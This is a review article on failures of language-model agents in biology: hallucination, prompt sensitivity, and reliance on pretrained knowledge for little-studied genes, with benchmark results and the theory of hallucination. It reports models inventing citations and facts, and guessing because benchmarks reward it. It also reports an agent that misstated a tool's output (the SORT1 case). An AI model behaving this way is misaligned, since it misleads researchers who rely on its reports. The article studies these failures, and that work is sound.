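# Hallucination, prompt sensitivity and reliance on pretrained knowledge in language-model agents for biology

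## Language-model agents, their three failures, and little-studied biology

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. This lets it answer questions, summarise papers and write code. Scientists began using chat versions in their everyday work from late 2022, and the limits soon became clear. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) list them in *AI for Biologists*: a chat model draws only on text from before a cutoff date, cannot trace an answer to its source, sometimes produces fluent false statements, and cannot run software or work on a data file.

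An LLM agent avoids some of these limits by running the model in a loop, in which it plans, calls a tool or writes code, reads the result and acts again. The language model inside an agent is called its backbone, and a developer can replace it without changing the rest of the agent. Biologists now have agents that name the function of groups of genes, plan gene edits and reanalyse existing data sets.

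### Some biology first

A gene is a stretch of DNA. About 20,000 human genes carry instructions for building a protein, and each has a short official name called a gene symbol, such as TP53 or MTOR. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and gene expression is the amount of that RNA. Single-cell data record expression one cell at a time, usually as a large table with a row for each cell, a column for each gene and a count in each entry. Genes usually act together, and a pathway is a set of genes whose products work on the same job, such as repairing broken DNA or passing a growth signal from the cell's surface to its nucleus.

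The direct way to find out what a gene does is to change its activity and observe the effect. CRISPR steers a protein to a chosen spot in the DNA, where it can disable a gene by cutting it; modified versions turn the gene's activity down or up without cutting. Each such intervention is called a perturbation. A perturbation screen perturbs many genes, usually one per cell, and measures the effects. A hit is a gene whose perturbation produces the effect the experimenter is looking for. Single-cell sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers cannot measure the same cell before and after a perturbation and have to compare perturbed cells with separate, untreated ones.

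Biologists publish their findings in papers, and specialists enter some of them into curated databases using a fixed vocabulary. The Gene Ontology is a widely used vocabulary for gene function. Its terms range from general to specific. For example, "acyltransferase activity" is a more specific term under "transferase activity". Each term attached to a gene is called an annotation.

### One pass through the loop

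Suppose a researcher has single-cell data from cells with and without a drug, and asks an agent which genes respond. The backbone receives the question along with descriptions of the available tools, such as a way to run code and a link to the Gene Ontology. It writes a short plan, then a request that names a program and its inputs in a set format, which developers call function calling. Ordinary software outside the model runs the program and adds the output, perhaps a list of forty genes whose expression changed, to the text that the model reads next. The model uses that text to produce the next step, such as querying a database for what the forty genes do, or repairing the code if it crashed. The surrounding software repeats the cycle, keeps the files, and pauses at key decisions for a person's approval.

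Other agents would choose the experiments. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a multi-round CRISPR campaign in which the agent chooses each edit based on the effect the user wants and the previous round's readout.

A language-model agent draws on two sources of information at every step. One is pretrained knowledge, which is everything the model learned in training, stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The other is the current run, which supplies the request, the data and the tool outputs. Gao and colleagues point out that recent information from the run can override older knowledge in the weights. Nothing in the agent's loop guarantees this, however, and the finished answer does not show which source a sentence came from. Longer reasoning does not help when neither source contains the needed information. According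 to Cai and colleagues, models that write out intermediate steps become more reliable on multistep problems but gain no information that was absent from training. Only documents, tools or other connected models can add that information.

### Three failures

A **hallucination** is a statement, identifier or citation that the model presents as fact without support in the world or in the supplied data. For example, an agent might support a claim about an obscure gene by citing a paper that doesn't exist. Hallucinations are most likely for facts that rarely appear in the training text. They are hard to count because a check of the literature can miss support for a claim. *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases* used abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for its literature check. Some claims that looked unsupported there may well appear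 in full-text articles that commercial models had in their training data.

**Prompt sensitivity** is a change in output caused by rewording the prompt without changing the task. For example, given the same table, an agent might rank one gene first when the user asks for "the most promising target" and a different gene first when the user asks for "the best target". The order of a list can also matter. In *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, the rank that a model gave to the gene behind a patient's disease shifted with the gene's position in the prompt.

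Where the output is a list of genes, a common yardstick for such changes is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one prompt yields TP53, EGFR, KRAS, MTOR and AKT1, and a reworded prompt yields TP53, EGFR, KRAS, TNF and VEGFA, the lists share three of seven distinct genes. The index is therefore 3/7, or about 0.43, although 60% of the first list is unchanged. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Replacing one gene in a list of five lowers the index to 4/6, or about 0.67. The index ignores order and measures only agreement, so two lists can match perfectly and both be wrong. Models also commonly choose words partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can differ. Rewording a prompt must therefore change the answer more than repeating it does before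 the difference can be attributed to the wording.

**Reliance on pretrained knowledge** becomes a failure when it replaces the evidence in the current run. An agent might report that TP53 responds to a drug because TP53 responds to many drugs in the literature, even though its counts in the supplied table have not changed.

### Pretrained knowledge and memorised data

Test designers often guard against a narrower problem, memorisation of the data set, which can occur when the test data or answers were in the model's training text. Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning4Sciences*, call the symptom "parametric memorization", meaning that a model solves a problem despite flawed logic because the solution was in its training data. One remedy for memorisation is an unpublished test set, since no model can have learned data that never circulated.

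Testing an agent on unpublished data does not rule out help from the rest of its pretrained knowledge. Suppose a laboratory screens for genes that help cells repair DNA and keeps the results private. Decades of papers already name many of the genes that such a screen will find, so an agent could list them without opening the file. A good score therefore shows that the agent did not copy out the answers, but not that it used the data. Cai and colleagues also warn that tests of gene annotation can become circular, because the same curated databases shaped both the models' training and the benchmark's correct answers.

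Still, pretrained knowledge is a large part of what makes an agent useful. Before the first round of a screen, a method that learns only from the screen's results has none to use and must start with more or less arbitrary genes, while an agent can start with genes from pathways that the literature ties to the problem. There is some evidence that this head start is real. *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* reports that language models matched or beat custom-built tools at ranking candidate disease genes from a patient's signs and symptoms, a task that specialists had thought required structured background knowledge. The paper also describes a time-based test on ClinVar, a public archive of gene variants and their effects on health, and concludes that the lack of access to the original training data had no impact on performance. If so, plain memorisation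 is an unlikely explanation, though older papers could still have supplied much of the background.

How well a language model performs with text alone depends on the question. Cai and colleagues cite results for BioReason, a system that feeds the output of a DNA model into a language model. When the question described a variant's gene and pathway in words, the language model alone named the resulting disease with 90% accuracy. When it had to judge from the DNA sequence whether a variant was harmful, its accuracy was 49%, about chance if the two classes were equally common. Adding a DNA model called Evo 2 raised that to 80%.

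### How unevenly people study genes

Pretrained knowledge of a gene can be no better than the literature on it, and the literature covers genes very unevenly. *Landscape of Gene Essentiality in Cancer Cell Death Pathways* reports 35,899 PubMed publications for MTOR and two for H2AC16, another gene in the same analysis.

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, linked human protein-coding genes to the papers about them as of early 2017. Five per cent of the genes accounted for half of the publications. The 16% of genes that had a report by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature of 2015, and 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full publication. Importance explains only part of this. The most-studied genes were three to five times more likely than the least-studied to be sensitive to disabling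 mutations, or to have a link to some human trait in genome-wide studies, but the gap in attention was thirteenfold. The counterparts of unstudied human genes in laboratory organisms are mostly unstudied too, so animal research does not make up for the missing work.

More recent counts show little change in how unevenly research is spread across human proteins. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every protein has the same number of papers and close to 1 when a few proteins have nearly all of them. It was 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. In 2022 the median protein had the equivalent of 34.2 papers (the method splits each paper among the proteins it mentions) and the mean was 277.1. Proteins with more papers in 2013 also tended to gain more afterwards, with a rank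 correlation of 0.94.

The most recent count, by Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, shows the same pattern, with tens to low hundreds of publications for most genes and more than ten thousand for a few. They caution that publication counts overstate how much is known about the most-published genes, because the totals mix discoveries with reviews, clinical reports and papers that use a famous gene only as a reference marker. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold below which a gene counts as little-studied. *Underexplored Molecular Mechanisms of Toxicity* sets it at 200 publications, where the curve of ranked counts bends most sharply.

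An agent can query a curated database when its training text has little about a gene, but the databases have little about such genes too. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that the number of articles about a gene closely tracked its number of annotations in every database they surveyed. An annotation may also carry very little information. Phan and colleagues measured this information in bits. Each term a protein carries adds log₂(1/p) to the protein's total, where p is the chance that a protein with the more general terms above it also carries that term. Among proteins with any experimental annotation of their molecular function, 36% had only the label "protein binding", which is worth 0.15 bits. A label carried by roughly nine in ten of these proteins would have that value. The best-annotated protein, DHX9, had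 184.5 bits.

Experiments are not biased toward famous genes, so an agent that works on real data will keep encountering obscure ones. Richardson and colleagues examined 15 genome-wide CRISPR screens, which together produced 9,268 hit genes. As a group, the hits were about as well studied as human protein-coding genes in general. The titles and abstracts of the 15 articles named 18 of the hits, and those 18 were significantly better studied than the rest.

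A model's training text therefore mentions a few genes in thousands of contexts and most genes in only a handful, often as one entry in a long list. Publication counts are only a stand-in for training text, but model performance is consistent with this pattern. Cai and colleagues report that language-model annotators do worse on orphan genes, which have no recognisable relatives in other species, and on organisms outside the standard laboratory set. Gene symbols are fixed, whereas symptoms go by many names, and *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* gives this as a reason to expect steadier recall of genes than of symptoms. A model may therefore reproduce a gene's symbol correctly but provide almost no correct information about the gene.

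### Recall, inference or luck

An agent's correct answer about a gene may come from pretrained knowledge, from the data in the run, or from a lucky guess, and accuracy alone does not distinguish these. Cai and colleagues describe a case with Paper2Agent, a system that turns the code behind a paper into tools for an agent. Given a DNA variant in a region that affects LDL cholesterol, the agent named SORT1 as the responsible gene and cited a score from AlphaGenome, a model that predicts gene activity from DNA sequence. Laboratory experiments had already established that SORT1 is the responsible gene, but AlphaGenome had given higher scores to two other genes, CELSR2 and PSRC1. The agent also reported that SORT1 expression falls, whereas the experiments show that it rises. The agent could have named SORT1 by recalling the published finding or by guessing among the three candidates, but not by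 faithfully reading AlphaGenome's output.

Other models show the same pattern. Ferdinan and colleagues cite a medical model that reached 95% accuracy in diagnosis while 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. Cai and colleagues also report that, in a later control, BioReason was as accurate with shuffled biological inputs as with intact ones, although its gain from Evo 2 had looked like good evidence that the DNA input mattered. For a famous gene, recall and a careful reading of the data will often lead to the same answer, so the answer alone isn't enough to tell which the model used. Recall is of almost no help with a gene that has only two papers about it, so the model has to use the data or guess.

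## Questions about genes that few people have studied

A model that has little to recall about obscure genes should do worse on simple questions about them than on the same questions about familiar genes. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this on human genes in *SciHorizon-Gene*. They linked records from NCBI Gene, the gene catalogue of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, to Gene Ontology annotations and PubMed abstracts, and generated more than 540,000 questions covering over 190,000 catalogue entries. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, but the catalogue also includes genes that produce only RNA, disabled copies of other genes, and predicted genes that nobody has characterised.

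Huang and colleagues gave 27 language models a sample of 2,710 questions. The newest models were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. None had tools or a database connection, so the results describe only the pretrained knowledge of an agent's backbone model.

Because the order of the options can change a model's answer, Huang and colleagues repeated each multiple-choice question with the correct option in every position, for a total of 9,010 answers per model. That total is consistent with 2,100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, plus 610 open questions. If so, guessing would score about 25% on the multiple-choice part.

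### Placeholder symbols and standard symbols

Huang and colleagues classed a gene as little-studied if its symbol is LOC followed by a number, which is a placeholder for a predicted gene that has no standard symbol yet. These genes typically have few papers about them. All other genes form the high-attention group. The researchers compared the two groups using questions about each gene's full name, chromosome, and type, such as protein-coding. The appendix to the January 2026 version of the paper gives the scores as percentages of correct answers.

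| Model | Full name: LOC / other | Chromosome: LOC / other | Gene type: LOC / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.2 / 99.2 | 36.2 / 68.8 | 54.3 / 93.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27.1 / 98.3 | 26.2 / 64.5 | 59.8 / 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0 / 99.4 | 30.6 / 63.3 | 47.0 / 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 / 99.5 | 35.8 / 42.0 | 53.6 / 85.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.5 / 95.7 | 15.2 / 24.0 | 62.0 / 64.6 |

Every model in the table did worse on the LOC entries, often by a wide margin. Lucky guesses make the difference look smaller than it is. If GPT-5 knew some of the chromosomes and guessed evenly among four options for the rest, its scores would mean that it knew the chromosome for about 15% of the LOC entries and 58% of the other genes, since 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.36 and 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.25 ≈ 0.69. So even for genes with standard symbols, the best models had large gaps in their knowledge.

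A few small models showed the opposite pattern. Ministral-8B named the correct type for 67.6% of the LOC entries and 48.1% of the other genes. It may have favoured a type that is common among LOC entries.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to exposure, since training data contain more text about genes that appear in more papers. They also mention that standard symbols contain clues and LOC numbers don't. Their design cannot separate these two explanations, because the LOC entries have both fewer papers and less informative symbols.

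The clue from a gene's symbol is strongest in the full-name questions. TP53, for example, abbreviates "tumor protein p53", so a model can often find the right option by matching letters. Gemma 3-4B, a small model, chose the correct full name for 73% of the genes with standard symbols but the correct chromosome for only 24%, about the same as guessing. The symbols could therefore account for most of the gap on full-name questions.

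The chromosome questions make a better comparison because most symbols give no hint of the chromosome, although some do (C9orf72 is on chromosome 9). GPT-5 still scored 33 points lower on the LOC entries. But a model may have trouble linking any fact to a long number, even if people have written a lot about the gene it identifies.

*Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* (Shang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that an uninformative identifier can be enough to make a model fail, even when the gene is well studied. One task in this older benchmark is to convert identifiers from Ensembl, another gene catalogue, to standard symbols. Ensembl identifiers are strings of letters and digits like the LOC symbols, but the task used 100 randomly chosen protein-coding genes that all had standard symbols. Some of these genes were presumably well studied,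 yet GPT-4o without web access got 99% of the conversions wrong.

The two groups in *SciHorizon-Gene* also differ in what they contain. Some LOC entries are numbered regulatory regions, which control genes but are not genes themselves. The high-attention group includes every gene with a standard symbol, even the many with hardly any papers. H2AC16, which has two publications, would therefore count as high-attention. Its symbol also marks it as a gene for a histone, one of the proteins that package DNA, so a model could answer some questions about it without having been trained on either paper.

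A cleaner test would use only genes with standard symbols and compare those that have many papers to similar ones that have few. Huang and colleagues already have the publication counts to do this. Until someone runs that comparison, their results support a narrower conclusion, that models from 2025 without tools know little about catalogue entries that have only a placeholder symbol. It is uncertain how much of that comes from a lack of papers.

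### Questions with no recorded answer

Huang and colleagues test for hallucination with questions about empty database fields. If NCBI Gene lists no synonym for a gene, the correct option is "no right answer", and any other choice counts as a hallucination. A second set of questions covers chromosome location in the same way.

Newer models did not always do better on the chromosome questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose "no right answer" 2.9% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 75.5%, GPT-4o 90.8% and GPT-5 55.6%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose it 23.7% of the time, less than half as often as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

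These results also explain why GPT-4o scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on the paper's main chromosome-location measure: GPT-5 chose "no right answer" less often. The scores are 56.2 for GPT-4o, 53.5 for GPT-5 and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each is the average of three parts, which cover LOC entries, genes with standard symbols, and questions with no recorded answer. For GPT-4o, it is (35.8 + 42.0 + 90.8) / 3. GPT-5 was about equal to GPT-4o on LOC entries and far better on genes with standard symbols.

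A model can score well on such questions with little knowledge of genes. If it tends to choose "no right answer" whenever that option is offered, it will do well whether or not it can distinguish a fact missing from the database from one it cannot recall. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model with a weak overall result, had the highest score on the synonym questions, 97.7%. Testing whether a model can recognise missing knowledge would also require counting how often it chooses "no right answer" when the database does contain an answer.

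An empty field is also weak evidence that no answer exists. Richardson and colleagues found that genes with few articles have few annotations. Curators may never have entered a synonym that appears in an old paper, so a model that remembered it would be right and still lose the point. The answer key also gives "no right answer" for COX3, a well-known gene whose location is known but is in the small, separate genome of the mitochondrion rather than on a numbered chromosome.

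When a gene had several correct answers, the models tended to give only some of them. Huang and colleagues found that every model had higher precision (the share of its chosen items that were correct) than recall (the share of the correct items that it chose). A chat model asked for the proteins related to a gene is therefore likely to leave some out, even if most of the ones it lists are right.

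### Biomedical models and added abstracts

The five models trained on biomedical text did poorly in *SciHorizon-Gene*, with overall scores between 27.7 and 41.3, while GPT-5 had the highest score, 61.9. Most of that difference may be due to the models' size and age, so it is fairer to compare each biomedical model with a general model of the same family. The overall averages need to be corrected first, because some general models have no score for the Gene Ontology task, on which every small model did badly.

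None of the three biomedical models had a higher average score than the general model it was compared with. On the seven tasks that both models completed, MedGemma-27B averaged 44.9, compared with 47.8 for the general Gemma 3 27B. Biomedical-LLaMA-3-8B averaged 36.8, compared with 44.6 for the closely related LLaMA 3.1-8B. BioMistral-7B scored about the same as Mistral-7B over all eight tasks (33.6 against 34.0), although it did much worse at matching ordinary symbols to full names. Huang and colleagues suggest that papers and clinical notes contain few of the structured facts in the test, such as which chromosome a gene is on. If so, training on more biomedical text of the same kind would help little.

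Another remedy is to give the model the relevant papers. Huang and colleagues asked the model for a gene's Gene Ontology terms twice, once with no added text and once with PubMed abstracts about the gene. The score for the model's answers combines precision and recall and gives partial credit for a term more general than the recorded one.

Abstracts lowered the scores of 15 of the 21 models that were tested both with and without them. GPT-5 fell from 50.0 to 36.4 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 47.6 to 25.0, but GPT-4 Turbo rose from 26.6 to 37.3. Across all models, precision stayed about the same on average, recall dropped, and the rate of unsupported terms rose.

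The scoring software counts a term as a hallucination if it cannot match the term to an official Gene Ontology name, so a model that copies an accurate phrase from an abstract can get the same mark as one that makes something up. The scores therefore don't show that reading papers makes models invent more biology. The prompt also told the models to answer from the supplied context. A model that followed this instruction would leave out correct terms that it could recall from training but not find in the abstracts, which alone would lower its recall.

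The experiment does show that putting abstracts in the prompt is a poor way to get a model to use standard vocabulary. An agent could avoid the problem by searching the Gene Ontology for each term's official name before answering.

Huang and colleagues also asked for short summaries of gene function. The abstracts hardly changed the scores for these (GPT-5 scored 35.7 with and without them), although the summaries became longer and more fluent. The score measures fluency and similarity to NCBI's own summary, so a false sentence in the right style could score well.

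### Why models invent rare facts

None of these results explains why a model gives a specific wrong answer about a rare fact instead of saying that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. A model can know a birthday only if the training text contains it, whereas it can work out an unfamiliar sum from the rules of arithmetic.

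Kalai and colleagues start their proof from the observation that producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. A language model can be used as a classifier that calls a statement true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. No classifier can do better than chance on a birthday that never appeared in training. They show that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, so a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must also state false birthdays.

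To put a number on this, they use the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number N of training examples. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to statements match how often such statements occur in the kind of text it learned from. The third term accounts for random variation in which examples ended up in the training data, and it shrinks as N grows.

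If the training text contains 10 million statements about genes, and 2 million of them are the only statement of their fact, the singleton rate is 0.2. If every question has at least 1,000 possible wrong answers, the second term is 0.002, and for N = 10 million the third is about 0.042. A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) would then give false answers to at least 0.2 − 0.002 − 0.042 = 0.156 of the questions, or about 16%. For a question about chromosomes, with 23 wrong answers out of 24, the second term rises to 0.087 and the minimum falls to about 7%, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are few options.

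The bound would hold even if a model memorised every fact it saw only once, because the formula uses these singletons to estimate how much the training data is missing. If 20% of the statements in a large sample occur only once, roughly 20% of further statements from the same source will concern facts that the sample does not contain. This standard method for estimating how much a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model has learned to give a definite answer about as often as its training text does, so it also gives definite answers about facts it has never seen, and nearly all of those answers are wrong.

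The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Gene facts only partly fit this. Related genes often have similar functions, for example, so a model can sometimes infer the function of an unfamiliar gene.
- The training text contains no errors, and there is only one way to state each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail.
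- The questions come up as often as they do in the training text. A test that gives equal weight to every gene contains far more questions about obscure ones, so its error rate could be much higher than the formula's minimum.

Companies don't disclose the training data for their commercial models, so outsiders can't calculate the singleton rate for gene facts. Publication counts can't substitute for it, because a gene with two papers might also appear on many websites that copy the same database record, and then the fact of which chromosome it is on would not be a singleton.

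The bound also applies only to well-calibrated models, which are mostly base models, trained to predict text but not trained further. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, such as one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is badly calibrated in their sense, so δ is large and the bound is uninformative. Further training could make a language model more like this system.

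Kalai and colleagues argue that, in practice, developers have reason to encourage guessing, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 36% sure of a gene's chromosome, guessing has an expected score of 0.36 points, while abstaining scores zero. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so abstaining would be better. They propose adding such penalties to the main benchmarks and stating them in the instructions.

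*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the theory, predicts that there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent references, because articles and books usually appear more than once in training text. Models invent them anyway, so the cause must be something else, perhaps the reward for guessing or how models store details such as page numbers.

Language models still seem more likely to invent references on less-studied topics, though the evidence comes from psychiatry and an older model. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six short literature reviews, two on each of three disorders (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). It invented 35 of the 176 references (20%). The share was 6% for major depressive disorder, which has a very large literature, and 28% for binge eating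 disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which have smaller ones. Most of the invented references that included a digital identifier had one that worked but led to an unrelated article. The study generated only one review per prompt, so another run could give different numbers, and three disorders are too few to establish a trend. The overall rate is close to the 18% that *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* reports for GPT-4 in 2023, although the topics differ. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references in that earlier test.

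### What changes when the model can look things up

A model that can query NCBI Gene can look up which chromosome a gene is on instead of relying on its training. Developers have studied this kind of database access mostly with GeneTuring, the benchmark that includes the Ensembl conversions. *GeneGenie* reports that the first version appeared in 2023 with 600 questions. The current version has 1,600, with 100 for each of 16 tasks, and covers gene names, locations, functions and DNA sequences. Shang and colleagues tested ten models and systems on these questions and graded 48,000 answers by hand.

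With web access, GPT-4o got 99% of the Ensembl conversions right, up from 1% without it. It also made far fewer errors in finding the official symbol for an alternative gene name and in locating genes on chromosomes.

Web access did little for questions about SNPs, positions where people's DNA can differ by a single letter. Shang and colleagues suggest that many SNPs are rare and have little documentation online. However, their system SeqSnap, which connects GPT-4o directly to NCBI's databases, answered every question about SNP locations correctly. The information was available, but an ordinary web search did not find it. For an obscure gene, it may therefore matter a great deal whether an agent queries the right database or just searches the web.

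SeqSnap follows the example of GeneGPT, an early system for connecting language models to NCBI. GeneGPT's prompt contains instructions for NCBI's search tools and a few worked examples. The model then writes the web address of a query, followed by an arrow that signals the surrounding software to run it. The original test in *GeneGPT* used nine of the GeneTuring tasks, with 50 questions each. GeneGPT's average score was 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.16 for GPT-3 without tools and 0.44 for Bing Chat, which could search the web.

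The models inside GeneGPT are no longer available. In *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026) rebuilt two versions with GPT-4o-mini. In the version that relies on the arrow, the score for locating a piece of DNA in the human genome fell from 0.42 to 0.07. GPT-4o-mini often did not write its queries in the expected format, and the system got stuck in a loop. In the other version, which uses a more flexible cycle of reasoning and action, the score for converting gene names rose from 0.02 to 0.92. A newer model can therefore make an agent worse if the software around it was designed for an older one.

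Abedini and colleagues also built GenomAgent, which divides the work among several agents and queries more than one database. It averaged 0.93 on the nine tasks, against 0.83 for the best version of GeneGPT, and cost about a fifth as much to run. They did not test the parts of the system separately, so it is unclear which change produced the improvement.

Looking up facts can also make up for a weaker model. On GeneTuring's questions about which genes are linked to a disease, a retrieval system called BTE-RAG raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 33% to 77% and GPT-4o's from 56% to 80%, according to *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 23 points to 3. Both models date from 2024. Current models may score higher without retrieval, but they would still need a database for facts missing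 from their training text.

GeneTuring takes its correct answers from public databases, and for several tasks the database is NCBI's own. An agent with access to NCBI can therefore look up those answers. This is reasonable, since biologists do the same, but a high score shows only that the agent can find a record and copy it correctly.

The same applies to most of the LOC questions in *SciHorizon-Gene*. The correct chromosomes came from NCBI Gene, so an agent that queried NCBI Gene properly should get nearly all of them right. GPT-5's 36% is a good reason to give agents database access, but it doesn't reliably predict how they would perform with it.

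Databases help much less with questions about what a little-studied gene does, because the record may be empty. Abedini and colleagues sorted the mistakes of their rebuilt GeneGPT and found that one type involved questions whose answers were not in NCBI. Another occurred when a long database response made the model lose track of the question. Neither GeneTuring nor *SciHorizon-Gene* tests what an agent writes after it has searched for a gene's function and found nothing. One could test this by giving agents real but empty records and counting how often they describe a function anyway. The closest existing evidence comes from GeneAgent, which checks its claims about groups of genes against databases. Even with the right data, models sometimes return gene identifiers that do not appear in the table they were given.

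### Bacteria, plants and other organisms

No comparable test seems to exist for bacteria, plants or other organisms outside the small set that laboratories study most. *SciHorizon-Gene* covers only human genes, and Huang and colleagues list other species as future work. In one GeneTuring task, the model must name the species that a piece of DNA comes from, which requires no knowledge of what any gene does. The species are human, mouse, rat, chicken, zebrafish, a roundworm and yeast, all well studied.

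Models would probably do worse on less familiar organisms, as Cai and colleagues report for language-model annotators. Many genes in newly sequenced bacteria have only a locus tag, a code of letters and digits that is no more informative than a LOC number. Unlike a model without tools, an agent can use BLAST, a program that searches for similar sequences, to find a related gene in a better-studied species and read about it. This only works if someone has studied the related gene, and similar genes can have different functions, so the agent would have to present the result as an inference.

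## Naming the function of a gene set, with and without database checks

Many experiments produce a list of genes. A drug might change the expression of sixty genes, or a protein study might find sixteen proteins that bind to one another. Biologists assume that genes that respond together, or whose proteins bind together, often work on the same process, so they try to name the set's shared function. Naming a shared function requires more of a model than answering the single-gene questions in *SciHorizon-Gene*, because the model has to recall something about each gene and then find what the genes have in common.

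The usual method is enrichment analysis. Software compares the list with curated gene sets, such as all the genes that carry a particular Gene Ontology term, and checks whether the overlap is larger than expected by chance. Suppose 1% of human genes carry a term. A random list of 50 genes would contain 0.5 of them on average, so eight would be very unlikely by chance. Because the software tests thousands of terms, it applies a stricter threshold to limit false positives.

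Enrichment analysis can only return functions that curators have already recorded. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) point out that gene lists that closely match a curated set are often the least interesting, since someone has already described their function. For other lists, biologists have to read papers about each gene and look for a function the genes share. A language model has many of those papers in its training text and can suggest a function in about a minute or less.

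### GPT-4 on real, mixed and random gene sets

Hu and colleagues gave each model a list of genes and one worked example, and asked for a short name, an essay explaining it, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. They told the model to answer "system of unrelated proteins" instead of giving a name if its confidence was zero. The models had no tools, so they relied entirely on pretrained knowledge.

The first test used 1,000 Gene Ontology terms for biological processes. GPT-4 received the genes annotated to each term and had to name the process. Since its wording rarely matched the official name, the researchers scored how similar the two were in meaning, then compared that score with the answer's scores for all 11,943 terms in that part of the ontology. For example, GPT-4 answered "DNA damage response and repair" for the term "response to X-ray". The similarity was only 0.54, but 99% of the other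 terms were less similar to GPT-4's answer.

GPT-4's name closely matched the correct term for 60.3% of the gene sets, meaning that the correct term ranked in the top 5%. A randomly chosen term would rank that high about 5% of the time. Another 13.1% of the names matched a broader concept, such as "lipid metabolism and trafficking" for genes that limit the breakdown of one type of fat. The remaining 26.6% did not match.

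Hu and colleagues tested whether the models could detect when a gene set had no shared function. For 100 of the terms, they made two altered versions of each gene set, one with half of the real genes replaced by random ones and the other entirely random. GPT-4 declined to name 87% of the random sets, while enrichment analysis found no significant term for 73%. For the half-random sets, GPT-4 lowered its confidence, whereas enrichment analysis nearly always returned a significant term. GPT-3.5 was about as good as GPT-4 at naming real sets but much worse at recognising random ones.

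A refusal is harder to interpret for little-studied genes. The random genes all had Gene Ontology annotations, so GPT-4 could often have had enough information about them to detect that they had little in common. It might give the same answer, "system of unrelated proteins", for a set of obscure genes that do work together, because it has no information about them. The test included no sets of this kind.

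The ambiguity matters in the second part of the evaluation, which used 300 gene clusters from experiments on drugs, viral infections and protein interactions in cancer. GPT-4 named 135 (45%) and declined to name the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that noisy data and less-studied genes may explain the refusals, but they don't estimate how many are due to each.

Enrichment analysis named more clusters (229), but many of its names fitted poorly. The researchers used the Jaccard index to compare each cluster with the full set of human genes associated with its proposed name. Requiring an index of at least 0.1 left 42 names from GPT-4 and 33 from enrichment analysis. Requiring at least 0.2 left 21 from GPT-4 and 4 from enrichment analysis, so specific names were uncommon with either method.

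One cluster of 16 proteins shows both an advantage of language models and a risk for obscure genes. Enrichment analysis ranked "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion" as the most significant term, because the cluster happened to contain three of the five genes with that term. GPT-4 suggested the regulation of cullin–RING ubiquitin ligases, protein complexes that tag other proteins, often for destruction. This is far more plausible, and Hu and colleagues count all 16 proteins as supporting it, compared with eight for the closest enriched term.

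The paper describes ANKRD39, one of the eight additional genes, as understudied and links it to the name through a predicted enzyme activity. GPT-4's essay mentions ANKRD39 only in the opening sentence of a paragraph, which lists twelve proteins. Judging by their titles, the three papers cited for that paragraph are about other genes. A name that fits the familiar members of a set can therefore make the evidence for an obscure member look stronger than it is.

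Four scientists checked 403 sentences from GPT-4's essays on 20 clusters and found literature support for every fact in 354 of them (88%). In another 15, GPT-4 put a gene in the wrong functional category, and the other 34 were speculation the reviewers could not verify. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that WDTC1 helps regulate the cell cycle and cell death, but published work links it to protein tagging, fat-cell development and obesity. A separate GPT-4 step added 489 citations to the essays. For 22% of these, the title and abstract did not clearly support the statement, although the full text might have.

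### How GeneAgent checks its draft

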